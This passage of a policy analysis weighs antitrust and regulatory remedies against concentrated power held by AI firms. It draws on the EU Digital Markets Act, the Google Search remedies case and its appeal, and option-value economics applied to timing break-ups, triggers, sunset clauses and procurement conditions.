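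The European Union took a different approach with its Digital Markets Act of 2022. The law applies to "gatekeepers", very large companies that stand between businesses and their customers. Broadly, the European Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has annual European revenue of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion. It must also run a service, such as an app store or search engine, with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the Union. The company can dispute the presumption, but it can't defend itself by arguing that its conduct makes the market more efficient.

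For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own products above its rivals' and must let users take their data elsewhere. The Commission doesn't have to prove that a particular violation hurt anyone. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and if the company keeps breaking the rules, the Commission can eventually order it to sell part of its business.

This avoids years of argument about harm, but some companies will have to follow rules they didn't need. Lancieri and Pereira Neto accept that such regulation is more likely to go too far than a remedy against one convicted firm. They consider it less risky than an industry-wide ban because it applies only to companies in a commanding position.

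A law on this model has an important advantage over antitrust in dealing with a power shift, because it can apply to a firm that nobody has accused of an offence. A firm that could shut down the tax office may never have broken a law, in which case an antitrust court would have nothing to punish. The imagined country could instead pass a law covering any firm that supplies more than, say, 30% of the AI labour its ministries use. Such a firm would have to give a year's notice before withdrawing a service, hand over its records on request and help customers leave.

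The legislature would have to choose the criteria carefully. The European criteria count consumers and business users, so the most dangerous firm in the country could escape them if it worked only for the army and the police.

### The Google Search case

In October 2020, the US government and a group of states sued Google over its dominance in search. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally protected its monopoly by paying companies such as Apple and Samsung billions of dollars a year to make it the exclusive default search engine on their browsers and phones. About half of all American searches went through the defaults that these contracts covered. Mehta decided on a remedy in September 2025, in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's 230-page *Memorandum Opinion* (2025).

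| | What the government wanted | What Mehta ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive contracts | A ban | A ban, with default deals limited to a year at a time |
| Chrome, Google's browser | An immediate sale | No sale |
| Android | A sale if competition hadn't recovered in five years, unless Google could show that Android wasn't to blame | No sale |
| Payments for default placement | An almost complete ban | Still allowed |
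| Google's search data | Sharing with rivals, including data on ads | Sharing of some data, but none on ads |
| Length | Up to 10 years | 6 years |

Google had proposed little more than a three-year ban on exclusive contracts. Mehta thought this would not be enough, because Google would keep the advantages the contracts had helped it build. Google collected as much search data in 13 months as Microsoft would in 17.5 years. The contracts could not account for the whole gap, since many people reached Google without them, but Mehta found that their contribution was more than marginal.

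Mehta held that the harsher the remedy, the more confident he had to be that Google's illegal contracts, rather than the quality of its search engine, had kept it dominant. This is close to Lancieri and Pereira Neto's rule. To establish that Google had broken the law, the government had needed to show only that the contracts reasonably appeared capable of contributing significantly to the monopoly. An appeals court gave the reason for this lower standard in the 2001 Microsoft case. If the government had to prove what the market would have looked like without the illegal conduct, monopolists would have an incentive to crush their rivals earlier. So Mungan and Wright's point about incentives can also support a *lower* standard of proof.

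The proposed sale of Chrome was too strong a remedy on this scale. Mehta found that Google's engineering and business decisions also explained much of its success. The sale would have been very disruptive, because Chrome depends on Google's computer systems and more than 80% of its users live outside the United States. The benefit would have been modest, since even the government's economist expected the sale to shift only 7% of searches to rivals.

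The ban on payments was a harder case because Mehta agreed that it could open up the market. The same economist predicted that it might shift 31% of searches, though he found her estimate speculative. But he worried about the companies that Google pays. They could keep Google as the default and receive nothing, which would save Google tens of billions of dollars, or switch to a worse search engine that paid them less. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, feared that lower payments could put Firefox out of business. Mehta admitted he couldn't predict these harms with any certainty, but held that the risk was reason enough to refuse the ban.

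He was less strict about the risk of doing too little. He acknowledged that if the payments continued, phone and browser makers would have every reason to stay with Google, which could weaken his other remedies, but the progress of generative AI reassured him.

### How the judge used uncertainty about AI

At the trial over Google's liability, no witness described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines. By the hearings on remedies, chatbots were a central topic. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of chatbots.

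Mehta used this partly to widen the remedy, because he didn't want Google to repeat with chatbots what it had done with search. He barred Google from making exclusive deals for its AI app, Gemini, and let AI companies such as OpenAI qualify for the search data Google has to share.

But he also treated AI as a reason for restraint. Investors had put hundreds of billions of dollars into companies better placed to challenge Google than almost any search company in decades. He wrote that this gave him "hope" that Google would not simply outbid them for default placement. He also thought a ten-year order might be out of date long before it ended.

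This is somewhat hard to reconcile with another part of his reasoning. When Google argued that AI had already made search competitive, Mehta replied that Microsoft had added AI to its search engine without, as far as he knew, gaining any market share. He therefore relied on AI when the government wanted a stronger remedy but not when Google wanted no further remedy. Both positions could be right if AI is a promising rival but not yet an effective one. But the hope that rivals will appear is weak protection if the monopolist can use its profits to keep them out.

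Mehta left the question open. He refused the payment ban only "at this time" and said he was prepared to reconsider it if competition did not substantially recover. But he did not want to commit himself in advance, and he refused the conditional sale of Android partly because the government had offered no evidence about whether a future sale would be feasible or how it would affect the market. Such evidence is hard to produce five years early, so a court that insists on it will seldom be able to threaten a stronger remedy from the start.

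Melamed (2025), in *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*, thinks Judge Mehta mostly fitted the remedy to the offence and was right not to order a break-up. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, thinks the remedies were too weak for such serious violations. His employer filed briefs supporting the government, and he was writing after Judge Leonie Brinkema, in a separate case, refused to make Google sell its digital advertising subsidiaries.

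### The appeal

Mehta entered his final judgment on 5 December 2025. Google appealed in January and asked for the ruling to be put on hold, as Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026) reported. Google argues that it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square", according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. The federal government and the states filed their own appeal in February.

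In its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), filed on 21 October, the US Department of Justice no longer asks for the sale of Chrome or Android and challenges only Mehta's refusal to ban payments. It argues that he never determined whether his remedies could restore competition without the ban. On its reading of the law, a judge must find a remedy that works, and can consider harm to companies such as Apple only when choosing between remedies that would work.

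The government also objects to waiting. It argues that Mehta might reconsider the ban later, but by then Google could have used its monopoly profits to fend off the AI companies, and the chance for competition might be gone. The states similarly say that Google will remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with what it gained illegally, as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

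The appeal was still undecided at the start of December 2026. Both sides had asked the court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. More than six years after suing, the government doesn't know whether the finding against Google will stand, let alone whether the remedy is strong enough. The two sides are also still fighting over what Mehta's order requires. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has complained to his court that the government's proposed measures go further than he intended.

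### When a narrow start is a mistake

Mehta's promise to reconsider is believable because Google can't dismiss him or repeal the antitrust laws. If competition doesn't recover, he can still order a stronger remedy, even if it comes too late for some of Google's rivals. A government facing an emerging concentration of power can't assume it will be able to do the same, because the people it is trying to restrain may be gaining influence over the courts and legislature that would have to approve a stronger remedy.

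In the tenfold table, if the firms are dangerous, breaking them up at once leaves a loss of 200, and the mixed package leaves 450. Suppose the government starts with the package and learns two years later whether the firms are dangerous. If they are and it can still break them up, the total loss is 250, because the delay did some damage. If it can no longer do so, the loss is 450. If the firms are harmless, the government keeps the package and loses 8, compared with 40 for an immediate break-up.

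If the chance that the firms are dangerous is 10%, the government should start with the package, even if it knows it will never be able to do more. A single alarm might put the chance at 22%. Starting with the package is then better only if the government has at least a 68% chance of still being able to break up the firms in two years. At 40%, it should break them up immediately. So between about 11% and 40%, the right first step depends on how likely the government is to keep the power to break them up, and evidence about the firms' conduct may not show that.

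Even in a healthy legal system, courts might not broaden a remedy. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that American agencies have now failed in all three of their attempts to break up big technology companies. Those attempts may have failed because the break-ups were bad ideas, as Melamed would say of the one involving Chrome. But a government that plans to start with audits and move on to a break-up if necessary should not assume that a court will agree to the break-up.

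Starting with a broad remedy also assumes that somebody will be able to narrow it later. That assumption is fairly safe for a break-up, but much less so for a remedy that gives a minister permanent authority over every AI system in the country, because the minister might refuse to give up that authority even if the firms turned out to be harmless. Fear of losing the chance to act is therefore a much better argument for splitting up a firm than for putting it under a minister's command.

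According to the leading American treatise on antitrust, which Mehta quotes, judges should usually resolve reasonable doubts about the remedy against the monopolist, because its illegal conduct created the uncertainty. A government lacks that justification if nobody has broken a law, but it could still put more of the burden of proof on whoever holds the critical position, as the Digital Markets Act does. A firm that could cut off the tax office is best able to prove that the office could manage without it, for instance by helping a rival run the system for a week.

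In the good version of the imagined country, the courts prevail against the firms and the tax office can leave its supplier, so the government can start with an audit and wait for the results. In the bad version, one firm has already had the law changed to escape a court order. The government may be less sure than it would like that the firms are dangerous, but a narrow order would give them another two years to influence the legislature. It would do better to use the strongest remedy that the courts can still enforce, provided it doesn't just transfer the firms' power to someone else.

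## Waiting for evidence and keeping stronger remedies available

A government that starts with an audit and keeps a break-up in reserve gives up some protection now for the chance to decide later with better information. Economists call the value of that chance "option value". It can be large, but it is zero if the government learns nothing while it waits or can no longer act on what it learns.

### Why flexibility has value

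The idea comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, used it to work out when a country should hold off developing wild land, and the economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Suppose a government can dam a valley now, or leave it alone and decide again in ten years. If it waits, it can still build the dam later, but it can't restore the valley after flooding it.

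Say the dam is worth 5 in the first ten years and 60 after that. The wild valley adds nothing in the first ten years and is then worth either 20 or 80, with equal chances, depending on how much people come to care about wild places. Its average later value is 50, less than the dam's 60, so a government that only compares averages will build at once and expect 65 in total. A government that waits ten years will learn the valley's value before it decides. Half the time it will keep a valley worth 80, and half the time it will build the dam and get 60. That averages 70, which is more than 65, so the government should wait.

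The option value here is 10, the gap between the 70 that the government expects if it can learn before choosing and the 60 it would expect if it had to fix its later choice today. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If W and D are the later benefits of the wild valley and the dam, and E means the average over everything that might happen, the option value is:

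E[max(W, D)] − max(E[W], E[D])

This value is never negative, because someone who sees the outcome first can still make the choice they would have made without seeing it. It also doesn't depend on disliking risk. Fisher shows that it is the same as the value investors put on being able to postpone building a factory until they know what its product will sell for.

Option value doesn't always favour waiting. If the dam would earn 15 rather than 5 in the first ten years, building at once would be worth 75 and the government should go ahead. Waiting would also gain nothing if nobody learned anything about the valley in those ten years.

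A dam is also an all-or-nothing choice, whereas governments can usually choose how much of a remedy to adopt. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the advantage of staying flexible holds more widely than economists had recognised, though it can fail to hold if people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later.

### The case for waiting and the case for acting

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, uses option value to argue against rushing into new AI laws. A regulator can act now or hold its authority in reserve until it knows where the problems are, and a premature law gives up some of that flexibility. Rinehart thinks the risk of waiting is modest because the American government already has powers to protect consumers and recall products, along with more than 500 regulations,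 standards and other documents that bear on AI.

Others use the same theory to argue for acting early. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, proposes that regulators who don't know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is should spend resources now to keep the ability to prevent it later. On this view, society should preserve its ability to correct its mistakes, and doing so may require a law.

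Both arguments are valid, because both kinds of mistake can be hard to undo. The OECD notes that a policy's costs can be irreversible, as can the harm it is meant to prevent. The economist Sims writes that in environmental policy, the money already sunk into a measure and the political difficulty of changing it often matter more than the irreversibility of the damage. Where power may become entrenched, the irreversibility of the damage could easily matter more.

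Rinehart's argument is strongest against laws that would create a large new agency. It is weaker as a general case for delay, because a regulator can't fall back on powers it doesn't have. The powers he lists mostly concern discrimination, deception and unsafe products. A government that waited and then found signs of domination might first have to ask the legislature for a new power, possibly over the firm's opposition.

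Asking how reversible each choice is also helps. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how far the effects would fade by themselves and how far people could reverse them if they tried. By that standard, a portability rule is easier to undo than a break-up, and no one can undo the release of a dangerous model.

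### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to how fast an economy should adopt AI. In their model, each sector can replace an old technology with one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't go back. Each year without a disaster is evidence that one is less likely. The best plan is therefore to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add the rest as confidence grows.

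Their 2023 working paper gives an example in which the new technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and when it strikes, half of the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to about 8%. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the economy should take about 40 years to adopt the new one everywhere. If the new one improves by 3.8% a year, adoption should take almost 60 years.

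In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly. They assume that the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so faster progress makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future a bigger part of the total, so a few years' delay matters relatively little. They admit that nobody has good estimates of the numbers, and neither 40 nor 60 years is a forecast.

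The model's general advice applies to a power shift better than its numbers do. In the model, private firms adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. One harm the paper mentions is disinformation that weakens democracy. When governments can't set a separate tax for each sector, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting low-risk sectors use the technology freely and keeping it out of the riskiest ones for a time. The imagined country could let AI run museum bookings before tax collection, and tax collection before the army.

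A lack of reported harm is much weaker evidence of safety when the danger is domination. People will notice a chemical spill, but a firm that could cut off a ministry may have no reason to do it for years. The firm would still have that power over the ministry, just as a kind master still owns his slaves after twenty years without incident.

### Learning by use

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate no matter how little it uses the technology. The original theory made a similar assumption, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls "independent learning" because information about the valley arrives with time whether or not anyone builds the dam.

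Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers the case where people discover AI's harms only by using it. Suppose an AI system brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 40% chance of also doing harm worth 3 in each. On average it loses 0.2 a period, so a regulator who could learn nothing more would ban it. But if one period of full use would reveal whether the system is harmful, the regulator should allow it for that period and then ban it only if it is. The trial loses 0.2 on average, but there is a 60% chance that the system proves harmless and brings a benefit of 1 in the second period, which adds 0.6 and makes the expected gain 0.4.

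That assumes the regulator can withdraw the system. If it couldn't, full use would lose 0.2 in both periods and the trial would be a mistake. Even then, Gans finds that a somewhat pessimistic regulator may do best to allow limited use to learn. A more optimistic regulator, who would otherwise have allowed full use, should allow somewhat less.

This is a good objection to waiting for its own sake. If the imagined country keeps AI out of its ministries, it won't find out whether they can change AI suppliers. It could move one small office to a new supplier, keep the old system ready, and see how long the switch takes.

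But a trial is less informative when its subject has a motive to pass. A drug has the same side effects whether or not anyone is testing it, but a firm that hopes to control the tax office can behave well until the whole state depends on it. A small trial can show whether the office is able to stop using the firm, but not how the firm would behave once nobody could stop using it.

Gans (2024) argues in a second paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, that making firms pay for harm after it appears often works better than restricting a technology beforehand. Firms that expect to pay take possible harms into account, and harmless technologies go ahead. This approach is attractive for faulty products, but it has a gap for emerging concentration, because a firm that the courts can no longer hold to account won't pay.

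### When the developer learns first

The developer of a technology usually knows more about it than the regulator. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo ask what a regulator should do if it doesn't know what the firm has learned or how willing the firm is to take risks. They assume the firm is more willing than society to take risks, perhaps because it is in a race or because others would bear much of the harm.

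Under the proposed rule, the firm can develop or deploy the technology freely up to a limit. The regulator raises the limit if its own evidence is reassuring and lowers it if the evidence is bad. Clinical trials of new drugs work much like this. A company tests a drug on a small group and needs permission before moving to a larger one.

Koh and Sanguanmoo are most worried about what they call "weak optimism". Each month without an accident makes the firm a little more confident, so it carries on, even though society would want the firm to stop if society knew what the firm knew. If the possible harm is large enough compared with the benefit, the losses have no upper bound unless something stops the firm. An ordinary tax may not be enough, because a tax set to match today's beliefs won't hold back a firm that keeps growing more confident.

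They also advise against subsidising development below the limit, because subsidies would encourage firms to ignore bad news. They cite the legal scholar Hilary Allen's complaint that financial regulators running similar schemes became "cheerleaders and sponsors" for the companies they had let in.

In the imagined country, the legislature could let any one firm supply up to 30% of the AI labour that ministries use. The limit might rise to 40% after a year in which every ministry had run for a week on another supplier's systems, and fall if any ministry couldn't do so.

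The paper assumes that a firm takes bigger risks than society would but is also worse off if it goes further with a harmful technology, so it stops voluntarily once it is sure of the harm. This assumption fits a power shift badly, because an executive who learned that his systems could make him impossible to remove might see that as a reason to continue. Leaving the firm free to act below the limit would then be less safe than the model implies, and the country would have to set the limit lower. The hard stop would still protect the country if somebody could enforce it, but Koh and Sanguanmoo leave political feasibility to later work.

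### A two-stage plan

The original loss table treated the choice of remedy as final. Suppose the government of the imagined country can instead adopt the mixed package now, investigate, and break up the firms later if the investigation points to domination. A late break-up does less good than an early one because the firms have had more time to gain power:

| | Benign relative decline | Emerging concentration |
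|---|---|---|
| Mixed package only | 8 | 45 |
| Break-up now | 40 | 20 |
| Package now, break-up later | 40 | 30 |

The government would carry out the late break-up only after an alarm. If the investigation is right 72% of the time, harmless firms escape a break-up 72% of the time and the plan's average loss is 0.72 × 8 + 0.28 × 40, or about 17. If the firms are dangerous, the average loss is 0.72 × 30 + 0.28 × 45, or about 34. More accurate investigations do better:

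| How often the investigation is right | Average loss if benign | Average loss if dangerous | Chance of emerging concentration at which the plan is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 17.0 | 34.2 | About 45% to 62% |
| 90% | 11.2 | 31.5 | About 19% to 71% |
| 100% | 8 | 30 | About 9% to 76% |

An investigation that is right 72% of the time therefore adds little. Even at a 50% chance of emerging concentration, the plan reduces expected loss by less than 1 compared with the package. With 90% accuracy, the reduction is about 5.

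The range is narrow because a late break-up saves only 15 if the firms are dangerous and still adds 32 if they are harmless. By the threshold formula, the government should order a late break-up only if it is at least 68% sure that the firms are dangerous. If it is 30% sure before the weaker investigation, an alarm raises that to 52%, so it should leave the firms alone. It would have to be about 45% sure beforehand for an alarm to raise that to 68%.

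It could also demand stronger evidence before acting. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier for tests of democratic erosion, a cut-off that condemned only 5% of harmless firms would catch about 32% of dangerous ones. The plan would then beat the package from about 25%, but even at 30% it would reduce the expected loss by only 0.3. Improving the investigation would help much more than changing the cut-off.

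All these figures assume that the government can still break up the firms after the investigation. If dangerous firms can block a breakup, the loss from them is 45 whatever the investigation finds. Harmless firms would obey the order, so a false alarm would still lead the government to break them up. The plan can then never beat the package alone, because the government could break up only harmless firms.

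In between, the plan's value depends on the chance that the government could still impose the break-up on dangerous firms. With a 90% accurate investigation, the plan can be the best choice if that chance is above about 19%. With 72% accuracy, the chance has to be above about 65%. A government with poor evidence therefore needs to be much surer that it will still be able to impose the break-up.

Suppose the investigation is 90% accurate, the chance of emerging concentration is 40%, and preparation raises the chance of being able to impose a late break-up from 40% to 80%. Preparation then reduces the expected loss by about 2. For comparison, imposing the entire package when it isn't needed leads to a loss 6 higher than transfers alone would. The government could therefore reasonably spend quite a lot on keeping the stronger remedy usable.

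### Triggers fixed in advance

A trigger commits the government to a particular action if it sees particular evidence. The imagined country could pass a law that applies when no rival bids for a ministry's AI work twice in a row. The current supplier would then have to give a competitor the access it needs to take over, unless the legislature voted otherwise. Normally a firm can stop a new remedy by delaying it, but with this trigger in place it would have to persuade the legislature to vote against the remedy.

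The action has to be one the government will still want to take after the alarm. If an alarm would leave it only 52% sure that the firms were dangerous, an automatic break-up would be a mistake, and the firms might reasonably expect the government to back down. By contrast, in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator never has a reason to abandon their moving limit, whatever it learns. A trigger for an audit or a freeze on new contracts would be more believable than one for a break-up.

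The supplier could keep the trigger from taking effect if the evidence came from its own reports, or if it could persuade a friendly rival to submit a sham bid. An official who has to certify that the condition has been met could withhold certification. The law could guard against this by letting any one of several parties, such as the state auditor, a court or a third of the legislature, start the process. A legislative majority could still repeal the trigger, but it would have to do so in public and before the evidence arrived, when its motive would be easier to see.

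### Sunset and review clauses

A law with a sunset clause lapses on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This answers Easterbrook's worry about mistaken rules that last forever, and it gives cautious legislators a reason to accept a remedy they aren't sure about.

But a law with a sunset clause expires if the legislature does nothing, which helps its opponents. The American ban on many assault weapons passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, and it expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. If the imagined country's audit law had the same clause, the three firms could end it without a repeal by keeping the legislature too busy or divided to renew it in the few months around the deadline.

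A sunset clause suits a power to command much better than a protection. A minister's power to license or forbid AI models should lapse unless legislators are still convinced he needs it. A protection such as the tax office's right to leave its supplier should stay in force while legislators review it. The minister's allies could still defeat the sunset clause by renewing his power without much thought, as the US Congress repeatedly did with surveillance powers from the Patriot Act of 2001 before some of them lapsed in 2020. Requiring votes from part of the opposition would make routine renewal harder.

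Reviews can't end a law by accident, but the government can ignore them or appoint a friendly reviewer. A review would have more effect if the reviewer could publish without permission and the legislature had to vote on the main recommendation within a set time.

### Powers and staff prepared before use

A legal power to break up a firm is of little use if nobody knows how to do it. After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States began requiring its largest banks to file "living wills", plans for how each could be wound up without a bailout. The imagined country could require similar plans from its three AI firms. Each firm would have to describe which data centres, models and staff would go into each part, which contracts would have to move, and how long customers would be without service. Outside engineers would test part of each plan every year.

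Gans describes investing in the ability to respond to harm as a form of insurance. His example is a library of historical records with time stamps that nobody can alter, so that people could still check the truth if someone later used AI to fake the past. A country has to create such a library before the fakes appear, just as it has to make an independent copy of the voter register before it needs one.

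Preparation costs money even if nobody uses it, so it is easy to cut from a budget. A minister could leave the posts empty, and a firm could hire away the best staff at several times their salary. Funding guaranteed for several years and a rule against staff moving straight to a regulated firm would help with both problems. The firms could also make a plan useless by writing it badly, so somebody else has to test it.

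Preparing powers in advance also creates a danger, because an official who wanted to take over an AI firm could use the detailed plan for breaking it up and the staff trained to carry it out. One body should therefore prepare the plan and another should decide whether to use it. A minister has much less to gain from misusing the power if a court has to approve the break-up and he can't choose who buys the parts.

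### Conditions on mergers and state contracts

Governments have the most influence over a firm when it wants something from them. Two AI firms that need permission to merge may accept conditions that a legislature would find hard to impose later. They could agree to keep their models, data and staff in separate units for five years, so that a later government could undo the merger if it had to. Otherwise they will combine everything within months, and separating it may cost so much that no court will order it.

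State contracts offer a similar chance. Before a tax office signs, it can insist on the right to keep running the system after the contract ends and on a copy of everything a new supplier would need. A supplier may well agree while it is competing for the work, but it will be much less willing once the office depends on it to send out tax bills.

Government purchases can also lock in a whole technology. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans recalls that heavy-water nuclear reactors were initially cheaper to run than light-water ones and probably safer. But the US Navy chose light-water reactors for its submarines, and private companies followed. The design then improved faster than others and became the standard almost everywhere. A defence ministry that chose one firm's AI for its own reasons could give that firm a similar lead in civilian use.

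The minister who wants the deal is best placed to remove these conditions. He may drop them to get a lower price or a faster start, and in defence he can keep the contract secret. A firm could also offer him a better model if the ministry gives up its right to leave. Standard terms that a minister can't waive without telling the legislature would make this harder, as would letting losing bidders challenge the contract in court. Even good terms have to be enforced, and a ministry that has never tried to leave its supplier may discover too late that it can't exercise its rights in practice.

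### Claims that time is running out

Most of these devices are easier to adopt before anyone needs them, so many people warn that the time to act is short. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, argue that AI agents, which can carry out long tasks for their users, are not yet widely deployed, so there is a "window of opportunity" to influence who benefits from them. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that concentrated power over AI often comes to legal attention only after design choices have reshaped society. They cite a survey which found that most AI rules deal with deployment and later stages, when earlier decisions may be hard to reverse.

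Wide deployment doesn't have to end the chance to change the rules, though they plausibly become harder to change once people rely on a system. Sharp and colleagues also think that cheap, capable agents could help small firms compete and citizens organise, which would make powerful people easier to resist. The greater danger is that everyone comes to depend on the same few suppliers, so a government should watch that dependence rather than the number of agents in use.

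Someone who posted a simulation on an internet forum in 2026 says society can intervene only until around 2027. In the simulation, AI companies gain power as they pull ahead and replace workers. The public takes a year and a half to recognise widespread unemployment as a crisis, and new laws take another two and a half years. Meanwhile, the companies spend increasing amounts on lobbying, which weakens new and existing laws. They hold 60% of all power by some point between 2031 and 2041, depending on how fast AI replaces workers. By then, more than 90% of society's resistance has no effect.

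The way these delays combine is the most useful part. Lobbying that would merely weaken a law passed today could defeat one that takes four years to pass. The date itself deserves much less weight, because it comes from assumptions that the simulation's creator partly concedes are weak:

- The creator would not be surprised if the dates were wrong by three to five years, so the window might have closed already or might stay open until 2032.
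- The effect of lobbying is, by the creator's own account, the part with the least evidence behind it. One of the figures used to calibrate it is a sevenfold rise in OpenAI's lobbying in a single year, a rate that can't last. Four more years of it would multiply the spending about 2,400 times.
- The simulation treats the AI companies more or less as one group, although they compete with one another, and it leaves out both the rivalry between the United States and China and any shortage of electricity.
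- The 60% threshold is a choice rather than a finding.

Public resistance in the simulation also begins only once unemployment is visible. A law passed beforehand would avoid most of the delay. The simulation's creator recommends a similar measure, a regulator with standing powers, and estimates that it would cut the political delay from 3–5 years to under 18 months. This is a good reason to prepare powers early, whether the window closes in 2027 or 2040.

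An exact deadline can itself do harm. People who believe they have one year left may support handing emergency control of AI to whoever promises to use it well. If the date passes and nothing obvious happens, some will conclude that the danger was imaginary, and others that it is too late to act.

For the two-stage plan, a yearly risk of losing the power to act is more useful than a date. If that risk is 20% a year, the government has a 64% chance of still being able to act after two years, just short of the 65% it needs when the investigation is right 72% of the time. If the investigation is right 90% of the time, the government needs only a 19% chance and could wait about seven years, although a break-up that late would probably do much less good than assumed in the table.

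Nobody can measure the yearly risk precisely, but a government can look at what happened last year. In the good version of the imagined country, where the firms still obey the courts, the risk might be 3% a year, so the government would have a 94% chance of being able to act on the result of a two-year investigation. In the bad version, the risk might be 40% a year, which would reduce that chance to 36%. That would be too low to justify waiting for the weaker investigation, and the government would have to choose at once between the package alone and an immediate break-up.
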